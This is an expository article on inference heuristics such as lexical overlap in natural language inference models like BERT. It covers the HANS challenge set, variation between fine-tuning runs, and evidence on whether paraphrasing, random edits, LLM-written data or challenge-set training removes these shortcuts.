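# Data augmentation and inference heuristics in language models

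## What are inference heuristics, and how do researchers detect them?

Language models that learn a task from examples often pick up rules that work on those examples but not on the task in general. An inference heuristic is such a rule in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Under the best-known heuristic, a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains the same words, so "the lawyer saw the actor" would imply "the actor saw the lawyer". One proposed remedy is data augmentation, which means adding training examples made by transforming, editing or generating text, without changing the model or the training procedure. Most of the controlled research on this remedy dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that is tiny by present standards. Work on larger models continues in 2026.

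### The task and its training data

In NLI a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either true or false given the premise. Given the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", the right label is entailment.

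That pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The researchers showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people independently chose a label, and in 98% of those cases at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed.

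Photo captions are short and describe visible scenes, so they leave out much of English. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so researchers can test a model on both familiar and unfamiliar genres.

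Google first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large collection of books and the English Wikipedia. Researchers then fine-tune it for NLI by adding a small classifier and running the MNLI training pairs through the combined model, three times in most of the experiments here. After each batch, they adjust the weights of both parts towards the correct labels, regardless of how the model arrives at them.

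A model can often find the right answer without comparing the two sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data (2018)* reports that a simple text classifier trained only on the hypotheses did far better than chance on SNLI and MNLI. This worked because the workers who wrote the hypotheses used shortcuts that hinted at the label. A quick way to write a false sentence is to put "not" in it, and a quick way to write a possible one is to add a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference (2024)* reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by language models, and that classifiers trained on one model's pairs do better on other models' pairs than on SNLI.

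### Three syntactic heuristics

The heuristics discussed here use both sentences, but only superficially. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three of them.

A model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This answer is right for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

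The subsequence heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", though it was the doctor who danced.

A model using the constituent heuristic answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, meaning a full branch of its parse tree. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the clause "the artist slept" is such a unit, but the premise does not entail that the artist slept.

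These rules are nested, because a grammatical unit of the premise is an unbroken stretch of its words, and an unbroken stretch contains only words from the premise. Every pair that falls under the constituent heuristic therefore also falls under the other two. The last example contradicts all three rules, while the example with the doctor's pay contradicts only lexical overlap. A model could follow the broad rule but make exceptions for some of the narrower cases, so researchers test each rule separately.

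Why would a model learn any of this? The main reason is that in MNLI the rules nearly always work. McCoy and colleagues went through the training set and counted the pairs that fall under each heuristic:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

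Each row includes the rows below it. A model that answered "entailment" for every pair with complete overlap would get only 261 of 392,702 training examples wrong, less than 0.07%, so training does very little to discourage this rule. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, that a dropped "not" signals contradiction, without giving up the overlap rule for other pairs.

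The imbalance probably comes from how people wrote the data. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers who had to produce a true sentence saved effort by reusing the premise's words. If so, other crowdsourced datasets should have the same slant, and a recent one does to some extent. *SEA-NLI (2026)*, a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a test that guessed labels from word overlap alone, treating high overlap as entailment, medium as contradiction and low as neutral. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 56.95% on the unfiltered data. After filtering, it was 54.09% on the normal version of the dataset and 39.66% on the hard one.

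### Building a test that the heuristics must fail

Counts like these show that a shortcut is available, but not that a given model uses it. The ordinary MNLI test set cannot show this either, because the same workers wrote it in the same way and the shortcut works there too. Researchers therefore need a challenge set, which is a test set built so that a model relying on the heuristic must fail on part of it.

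McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has thirty sentence templates, ten for each heuristic. In each set of ten, five templates produce pairs that the heuristic labels correctly and five produce pairs that it labels incorrectly. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the form noun, preposition, noun, verb, and produces "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times to make 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

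Several precautions make a failure on HANS easier to interpret. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "the book read the student". Each verb that matters to a template occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in every construction the template needs, so a failure can't be explained simply by the model's unfamiliarity with the verb in that construction. The categories also don't overlap, so a pair in the lexical overlap category is never also a subsequence. Because it is often unclear whether a HANS pair is neutral or a contradiction, HANS merges the two into "non-entailment" and accepts either label as correct for those pairs.

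The 2019 paper tested four models, all trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words between the sentences without information about their order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines words into phrases along a parse tree. The fourth model, BERT, was the state of the art at the time. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 on HANS.

| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
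|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ESIM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SPINN | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The result was more or less inevitable for DA, since a model that ignores word order cannot distinguish who paid whom, but it was not inevitable for BERT. Other work had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs that simply swap the two ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"). McCoy and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data was largely at fault, because BERT had the grammatical information but training on MNLI did little to encourage its use.

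People do not fail in this way. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. The 76% excludes 105 of the 200 workers, who each got at least one very easy control question wrong. HANS is harder for people than MNLI, on which workers from the same platform scored 92% in an earlier study. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Sentences like these are somewhat confusing, but confusion alone does not explain accuracies of 0.98 on entailments and 0.16 on non-entailments.

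A challenge set can only detect heuristics that its makers thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads unlabelled MNLI pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label. The language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how far the tested model's probability for the associated label falls. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, three of them variants of lexical overlap. BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data, but neither model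 relied on it, so a strong correlation in a dataset is poor evidence about what a model does. The method misses patterns that a line of code cannot express, and an edit that removes one pattern often removes others with it.

### Reading a HANS score

Papers often report HANS as a single number, and the number is easy to misread. Min and colleagues give BERT's overall accuracy as 0.57, averaged over 100 fine-tuning runs. It is the mean of six parts:

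(0.96 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.28 + 0.05 + 0.13) / 6 = 0.57

The first three are the entailment cases for overlap, subsequence and constituent, and the last three are the non-entailment cases in the same order. BERT's accuracy of 0.57 averages nearly perfect results on the entailment half of the test and results far below chance on the non-entailment half. Consistent use of the heuristics would produce this pattern, whereas random guessing would give accuracy near chance on both halves.

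A model that always answered "entailment" would score exactly 50% overall, as would one that always answered "non-entailment". Random guessing would also score 50% on average. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models (2026)* reports an overall score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model, which is compatible with any of these three behaviors. The overall score can also obscure progress, because a remedy that raises accuracy on the non-entailed overlap cases by 12 points and changes nothing else raises the overall score by only 2.

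The useful figure is therefore accuracy on the non-entailment half, compared with accuracy on the entailment half. A remedy that only makes a model less likely to answer "entailment" will raise the first and lower the second, replacing one bias with another. Among recent work, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training (2026)* still uses HANS this way to check fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models, and identifies the non-entailment cases as where the gains occur.

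### One hundred runs of the same model

The single BERT model in the 2019 table scored 0.16 on non-entailed overlap cases, while the average over 100 runs is 0.28. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of chance variation between runs, which turned out to be large.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same training pairs, and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier added to BERT and the order of the examples. The 100 models behaved similarly on MNLI, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

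On HANS, accuracy varied widely between runs. It ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed overlap cases. On subject-object swaps it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, and on pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" it ranged from 4% to 76%. This chance variation was concentrated in certain constructions. Accuracy varied little on others, and on some every run failed, including non-entailed passives, where no run exceeded 4%.

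MNLI accuracy does not reveal any of this. MNLI is an in-distribution test here, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the training data, while HANS is an out-of-distribution test, with examples from a different source. McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small accidents decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity (2023)* summarises later work by Juneja and colleagues on where these solutions lie. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the model's error is the height of the ground, the runs that did relatively well on the overlap cases lie in one basin and the runs that ignored word order lie in another. The two groups look more like two separate solutions than noise around a single one, and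 both score 84% on MNLI.

Holding the pretrained BERT fixed probably understated the problem. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times and fine-tuned each resulting model five times. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of those examples, compared with 81.9% for two models from different pretraining runs.

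Variation between runs makes it hard to show that added data removes a heuristic. Scores on the non-entailed overlap cases have a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. If a researcher trains one model with the added data and one without, and the data has no effect, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 times the square root of 2). If the scores are normally distributed, a "gain" of 17 points or more would occur roughly one time in six. For subject-object swap, the standard deviation of the difference is 24 points. One run of each model can therefore support only a claim about a very large effect. Averaging five runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 17 points to about 8.

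Sellam and colleagues propose a more careful procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, for analyzing δ, the difference in average score between models with and without the intervention. The procedure randomly samples both the training runs and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and computes δ on the sample. It does this about a thousand times, and the spread of the results indicates how much of δ could be due to luck in the runs or in the choice of test examples. Where possible, it compares each model that received the intervention with one from the same pretraining run that did not, so that the luck of pretraining largely cancels out.

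Seven years later, HANS accuracy still varies between runs. With three runs per condition, Ravuru and Srivastava found an overall HANS accuracy of 52.4% for ordinary BERT. The best remedy they tried on it averaged 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. RoBERTa without any remedy scored higher and varied less, at 74.5% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

### Three tests of a gain

Even if a gain is real and holds up over many runs, its meaning depends on what the test contained. For example, a researcher might add subject-object swaps to MNLI, using sentence pairs in which "the senators" and "the artist" switch places, and label them all non-entailment.

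The easiest test uses new examples of the added construction, in this case more swaps with different nouns and verbs. A model that passes has not merely memorised particular sentences, but it may have learned only one additional narrow rule, for instance that two nouns trading places around a verb means "non-entailment", and kept the overlap heuristic for everything else.

A harder test uses constructions that were not added to the training data, such as relative clauses, prepositional phrases and passives. HANS suits this test well because a researcher can add some of its thirty templates to the training data and hold back the rest. Success on the held-back templates is better evidence that the model has started to use information about who did what to whom, provided that it still accepts the true entailments among them. A model that has learned to treat every reordering as a non-entailment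 would wrongly reject the inference from "The lawyer was advised by the actor" to "The actor advised the lawyer".

The remaining test uses a different dataset, with its own vocabulary, sentence lengths and subject matter. McCoy and colleagues used a set by Dasgupta and colleagues that consists of comparisons ("X is not more nasty than Y"), a construction absent from HANS, in sentences that are often nonsensical. This test is informative only if the heuristic fails on the new dataset. A good result on SNLI, for example, is no evidence that a model has stopped using the overlap rule. SNLI differs from MNLI in genre and source, but people wrote it to much the same instructions, and Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 80% on SNLI but 52.4% on HANS.

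What a HANS score measures depends on the training set. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on new examples from all thirty HANS templates, so the score measured only performance on further examples of the same constructions. Min and colleagues added transformed MNLI sentences instead, so HANS was a different dataset from the one they augmented, and most of its templates used constructions absent from the added examples. The same HANS score can therefore be weak evidence of generalization in one paper and fairly strong evidence in another.

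## Do paraphrasing and random word edits remove heuristics?

The most widely used forms of data augmentation rewrite a training example, keep its label and add the result to the training set, in the hope that more varied wording will help the model generalize. They take little effort and work for almost any text classification task, but they do not target any particular heuristic. They may not remove inference heuristics, because if an example fits a heuristic based on word overlap, a rewrite that changes neither the overlap nor the label fits it too.

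### How the methods work

Wei and Zou (2019) proposed Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a set of four random edits. Synonym replacement exchanges some words for synonyms from a dictionary. Random insertion adds a synonym of some word in the sentence at a random place. Random swap switches the positions of two words, and random deletion drops each word with a small probability. For each new sentence, a program picks one of the four. The number of words it replaces, inserts or swaps is n = αl, where l is the sentence length and α is roughly the share of words to change. An α of 0.1 worked well across their tasks, which means two edits in a sentence of twenty words.

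Back-translation machine-translates a sentence into another language, often German, and then back into English. The result is usually a paraphrase, but sometimes it is the original sentence.

*SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) generates new sentences by corrupting existing ones and reconstructing them with a pretrained model such as BERT. To corrupt a sentence, it selects a share of the words, masks 80% of them, replaces 10% with random words and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The new sentence is usually fluent but may mean something else. It either keeps the original label or gets a new one from a classifier trained on the original data.

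### What happens to word overlap

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", so the pair supports the lexical overlap heuristic. The rewrites below are invented examples of what the method could produce. The label stays "entailment" in every row unless someone relabels the pair.

| Method | Premise | Hypothesis | Complete overlap? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
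| Synonym replacement | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor compensated the judge | No | Entailment |
| Random insertion | The judge was paid by the performer actor | The actor paid the judge | Yes | Entailment |
| Random deletion | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid judge | Yes | Entailment |
| Random swap | The judge was paid by the actor | The judge paid the actor | Yes | Neutral |
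| Back-translation | The judge got paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Yes | Entailment |
| SSMBA | The judge was paid by the actor | The actor hired the judge | No | Neutral |

Overlap remains in four of the six rows. In the other two, the heuristic no longer applies, so those pairs can't be counterexamples to it. MNLI already has more than 128,000 entailments without complete overlap, and models trained on them still use the heuristic.

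In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. If a program adds one rewritten copy of every training pair, and a fraction r of the rewrites preserve complete overlap regardless of label, the counts become 2,158(1 + r) and 261(1 + r). The share that supports the heuristic is still 89%, and adding more copies per pair does not change it.

Random edits can change how well the overlap heuristic fits the training data, but mostly by producing wrong labels. A single random swap in "The actor paid the judge" has a one in ten chance of exchanging the two nouns. The program then labels the reversed sentence an entailment, which directly trains the model to use the heuristic. Deletion can have the opposite effect. If the premise is "The actor paid the judge" and the hypothesis adds "yesterday", the label is neutral, and deleting "yesterday" leaves two identical sentences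 still labeled neutral. A model might learn from such pairs to rely less on overlap, but not to work out who paid whom.

Wei and Zou checked whether their edits preserve labels by training a network to classify statements as pros or cons. The network's internal representations of edited sentences lay close to those of the originals. This is reasonable evidence for that task, where a few words usually determine the label, but weak evidence for NLI, because a network insensitive to word order would pass the same check.

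### Accuracy on ordinary test sets

EDA did help the models Wei and Zou designed it for, which were recurrent and convolutional networks without BERT-style pretraining. Across five tasks, such as classifying reviews and questions, it raised their average accuracy by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full datasets. Wei and Zou warned that pretrained models might gain little.

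Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested EDA and back-translation on five classification tasks and six datasets, using 500 to about 8,000 training examples. They used three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each combination, they tried 30 training settings, ran the best one 20 times and averaged the ten runs with the best validation scores. They then compared the better of the two augmentation methods with no augmentation, which favors augmentation.

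It still did not win consistently. Averaged over the six datasets, BERT gained 1.1 points with 500 examples and 0.6 with the largest training sets. XLNet gained 0.6 and lost 0.01, while RoBERTa lost 0.1 and gained 0.03. The one large effect was for BERT on MNLI:

| Model | MNLI training pairs | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2,000 | 62.5% | 64.9% | 66.5% |
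| BERT | 8,000 | 72.9% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| XLNet | 2,000 | 72.1% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| XLNet | 8,000 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa | 2,000 | 77.9% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| RoBERTa | 8,000 | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% |

(RoBERTa's 72.6% probably reflects a few failed runs, since its confidence interval is much wider than the others here.)

Longpre and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for BERT's gain. NLI may be hard to learn from so few examples, or the edits may have weakened cues such as "not" by spreading them more evenly across the labels. The experiment gives the second reason little support, because the same cues also predict labels in the MNLI test set, and because RoBERTa gained nothing even though it also trained on data with these cues.

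They explain the overall result by suggesting that pretraining already supplies the variety that augmentation is meant to add. They looked at movie reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but an older network classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these contained 206 words that occurred nowhere else, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. If this explanation is right, generic rewriting is unlikely to remove heuristics, because BERT's failures on HANS do not come from unfamiliar words.

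Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, compared twelve augmentation methods on paraphrase detection, sentiment and two-label NLI, using GPT-2 and a larger version of BERT. They either mixed the original and augmented data or trained on the augmented data first and the original data afterwards. With the full training sets, only one of the 48 combinations of method, model and schedule beat the unaugmented model, with an average F1 of 0.9032 against 0.9028. With a tenth of the data and mixed training, nine of the twelve methods helped BERT and none helped GPT-2.

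One of the twelve methods switched the subject and object of a sentence but kept the original label, which for NLI is the harmful swap described above. Yet with mixed training on the full data, BERT's average F1 over the three tasks fell only from 0.903 to 0.896, and with half the data GPT-2's rose from 0.880 to 0.888. Ordinary test scores are evidently not a good way to tell whether added data teaches a model to ignore who did what to whom.

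Task difficulty also seems to matter. In *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on eleven datasets with ten labelled examples per class, and concluded that word-level edits help on easier tasks and can hurt on harder ones. Replacing unimportant words raised accuracy at sorting Yahoo questions by topic from 56.6% to 59.3%. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, every word-level edit lowered the score, from 12.9 to between 5.2 and 7.8, where 100 is perfect. This is unsurprising, because an edit that breaks the grammar also changes the right answer. The confidence intervals are wide, so these numbers are suggestive at best. The MNLI results don't show whether augmentation helps, because accuracy was close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, both without augmentation (35.2%) and with it (32.6%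 to 35.5%).

### The best case: SSMBA on unfamiliar genres

SSMBA has the strongest NLI results of this family. Ng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one MNLI genre at a time, generating five new examples from each original, and tested it on all ten genres. SSMBA raised average accuracy on the genres not used for training from 80.6% to 82.4%, a statistically significant gain, while back-translation reached 81.0% and EDA fell to 80.3%. SSMBA also raised accuracy on the training genre from 84.3% to 85.7%. These are averages over five runs per model.

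Rewriting can help a pretrained model with unfamiliar text. But the overlap heuristic probably works in every MNLI genre, so a model could gain 1.8 points on new genres and still fail HANS completely. Ng and colleagues also used ANLI, a dataset whose writers looked for examples that strong models got wrong. They trained on one of its three rounds and tested on the others. SSMBA raised accuracy on the training round by six points but left accuracy on the other rounds unchanged at 43.8%.

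Relabelling with a classifier trained on MNLI can correct some labels that the reconstruction has made wrong, but the classifier is likely to use the overlap heuristic itself. It would probably label "The judge paid the actor" as "entailment", and the new training data would contain that mistake.

### Paraphrases written by large language models

Large language models write better paraphrases than the older methods. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, checked a tenth of their generated data by hand and found that every paraphrase from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in that sample had kept its label. 98% to 99% of back-translations also kept theirs, but about 80% of the back-translations were duplicates.

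This quality helps mainly when data is very scarce. Cegin and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers 267,300 times on sentiment, news and intent datasets. With 5 to 20 original examples per label, paraphrases from language models gave accuracy 2% to 11% higher, in relative terms, than the best older method, in which BERT inserts words into a sentence. With 30 or more examples, the advantage shrank to between 0.5% and 4%, and the older method won more often. These figures are for full fine-tuning, but training only a small set of added weights showed the same trend. The older method also cost about a sixteenth as much.

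Even with scarce data, the benefit of augmentation may not come from new wording. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) used plain copies of the existing examples as a control. They tested five rare emotions, with 75 to 291 examples each, in a dataset of Reddit comments. For a small version of BERT, average F1 on these emotions was 0.17 without augmentation, 0.31 with copies, 0.31 with the best GPT-4 paraphrases and 0.39 with back-translation by the commercial translator DeepL. A second model did better with one set of GPT-3.5 paraphrases (0.39) than with copies (0.33), but most of the other sets did worse than copying.

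Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, found much the same with eleven methods and 5,000 training examples per dataset. In classifying 28 emotions of very unequal frequency, average F1 was 0.18 without augmentation, 0.24 with paraphrases from Llama 3.1, and 0.28 with either EDA or back-translation. The best method, which only repeated real training examples, scored 0.29. All the models trained for three passes through their data, so doubling the data also doubled the number of updates, and some of the gain may come from longer training.

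For ordinary accuracy on larger, balanced datasets, the newer paraphrases have not clearly changed the 2020 conclusion. In Inoshita's three balanced datasets, almost every method scored within half a point of the others. However, Inoshita cites an average improvement of 10.52% on balanced benchmarks for *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a language model specifically to write varied paraphrases.

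None of these experiments with model-written paraphrases tested NLI heuristics. The closest evidence concerns entirely new pairs. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 to write MNLI-style examples and collected 1.8 million. Pairs with complete overlap made up 3.9% of the generated entailments, compared with 1.6% of those in MNLI. By their counts, about 90% of the complete-overlap pairs in MNLI are entailments, compared with 92% in the generated data.

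Zhang and Pavlick then trained Llama 2 classifiers further on up to 73,080 of these pairs. They had expected accuracy on HANS to fall as accuracy on MNLI rose, but this happened clearly in only one of six starting conditions. The generated pairs also did not reliably reduce use of the heuristic. In most conditions, training on the same number of extra MNLI pairs instead raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less. As a check, they also selected generated pairs so that all the entailed pairs, and only those, had complete overlap. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap cases then fell towards zero, showing that the classifiers were sensitive to the link between overlap and label.

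A stronger paraphraser is unlikely to remove the heuristics. One that preserves meaning better also preserves the label more reliably, and it still has only MNLI's 261 counterexamples to paraphrase. *SALAD* (2025), a method designed to reduce shortcuts, therefore combines label-preserving variants with examples that a language model has edited to change the label.

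## Does training on challenge-set examples teach the task or only the test?

Half of the pairs in HANS are counterexamples to a heuristic, and paraphrasing cannot supply such pairs. The most direct remedy is to train a model on more pairs like these. This can greatly raise challenge-set scores, but a model can also score well by learning the quirks of the challenge set. To check whether a model has learned the task or only these quirks, researchers withhold some kinds of example from training or change how they build the test.

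### Adding examples from the HANS templates

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs. Half of the new pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and half contradict it. Although the additions were only about 8% of the size of MNLI, they reduced the share of complete-overlap pairs that support the heuristic from 89% to 53%.

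| Model | HANS non-entailment: overlap | HANS non-entailment: subsequence | HANS non-entailment: constituent | MNLI accuracy before | MNLI accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Before retraining, no model scored above 0.16 in any of the three HANS columns. After retraining, every model still scored at least 0.92 on the entailment half, so the models did not simply switch to answering "non-entailment". DA, which ignores word order, still failed many of the overlap cases. It also lost 6.4 points on MNLI, and SPINN lost 3.1. BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much because ordinary BERT runs differ by up to 1.2 points.

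The experiment shows that BERT and ESIM can label these constructions correctly, and that they had not learned to do so from MNLI. But there are only thirty templates, so a model could also score 100% by memorizing each one.

### Withholding some of the templates

To check for memorization, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments with each model. Each time they withheld six of the thirty templates from the added data and tested the model on those six. The table gives BERT's accuracy on some of the withheld templates and its average over all thirty.

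| Withheld templates | Non-entailment: MNLI only | Non-entailment: with added data | Entailment: MNLI only | Entailment: with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("Probably ...", "Certainly ...") | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overlap with prepositional phrases | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overlap with relative clauses | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Clause after a verb ("said that ...", "remembered that ...") | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
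| Clause after a conjunction ("Unless ...", "Because ...") | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Passives | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all thirty templates | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The adverbs are the most convincing success. "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" entails that they did, while "Probably the artists saw the authors" leaves it open. Both templates were absent from the added data in the same experiment, yet BERT told them apart. Presumably it had learned in pretraining how "probably" and "certainly" differ, and training on the other templates led it to use that knowledge. BERT also succeeded on subject-object swap, where accuracy on the withheld template rose from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the swap result, because none of the 100 ordinary BERT runs described earlier exceeded 66.2% on swaps.

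BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly every example with a clause after "unless" or "because", even when the clause was entailed, as in "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" with the hypothesis "The banker ran". Its high accuracy on the non-entailment examples therefore does not show that it learned to tell entailment from non-entailment in sentences of this form.

Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The added data in that experiment contained no such pairs, but it did contain a thousand non-entailed passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". A model can label all thousand correctly by learning that a passive premise means "non-entailment", without working out who helped whom, but that rule mislabels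 every entailed passive. McCoy and colleagues think this rule is the likely cause of the drop, and all four of their models scored 0% on entailed passives. When the added data included both kinds of passive, BERT labeled both correctly because the passive alone no longer predicted the label.

Averaged over the thirty withheld templates, BERT's accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 1.00 when every template was in the training data. Accuracy rose by 44 points on the non-entailment half and fell by 25 on the entailment half, so the improvement is partly real transfer and partly a new bias towards "non-entailment".

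### Transfer to comparatives

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparatives, after training it on MNLI and all thirty templates. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 0.28 to 0.73 for short pairs, but only from 0.26 to 0.33 for long ones. BERT labeled the entailed pairs correctly both before and after, so the gain did not come from a general shift away from answering "entailment".

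The long pairs compare things like "the famous and arrogant cat" with "the dog with glasses in a white dress". McCoy and colleagues suggest that the added data helped less on these pairs because most HANS sentences are short. If so, BERT learned to use word order mainly in sentences of the length it was trained on.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked the relevant examples, or because it cannot learn the task. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to distinguish these causes. They train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on both the original and the challenge test sets. They then continue training on a small number of challenge examples, up to 1,000, and stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes. Then they measure both accuracies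 again.

| What happens | What it suggests | Challenge sets with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge accuracy rises to near the original level, and original accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither accuracy changes much | The model has a weakness that more examples do not fix | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Original accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label shares or quirks | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

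The first five challenge sets are NLI "stress tests" by Naik and colleagues. Most of them alter MNLI pairs without changing the label. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". With only 100 examples of either, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge accuracy. Passing the word overlap test is weaker evidence that a model has stopped using the overlap heuristic than the test's name implies, because a model can pass by learning to ignore one fixed phrase.

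The spelling test misspells words, and the length test adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. Neither ESIM nor DA improved much on either test. A version of ESIM that also reads individual characters did no better on misspellings, so the problem was not just that the model treated misspelled words as unknown. The length result matters less because ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points to begin with.

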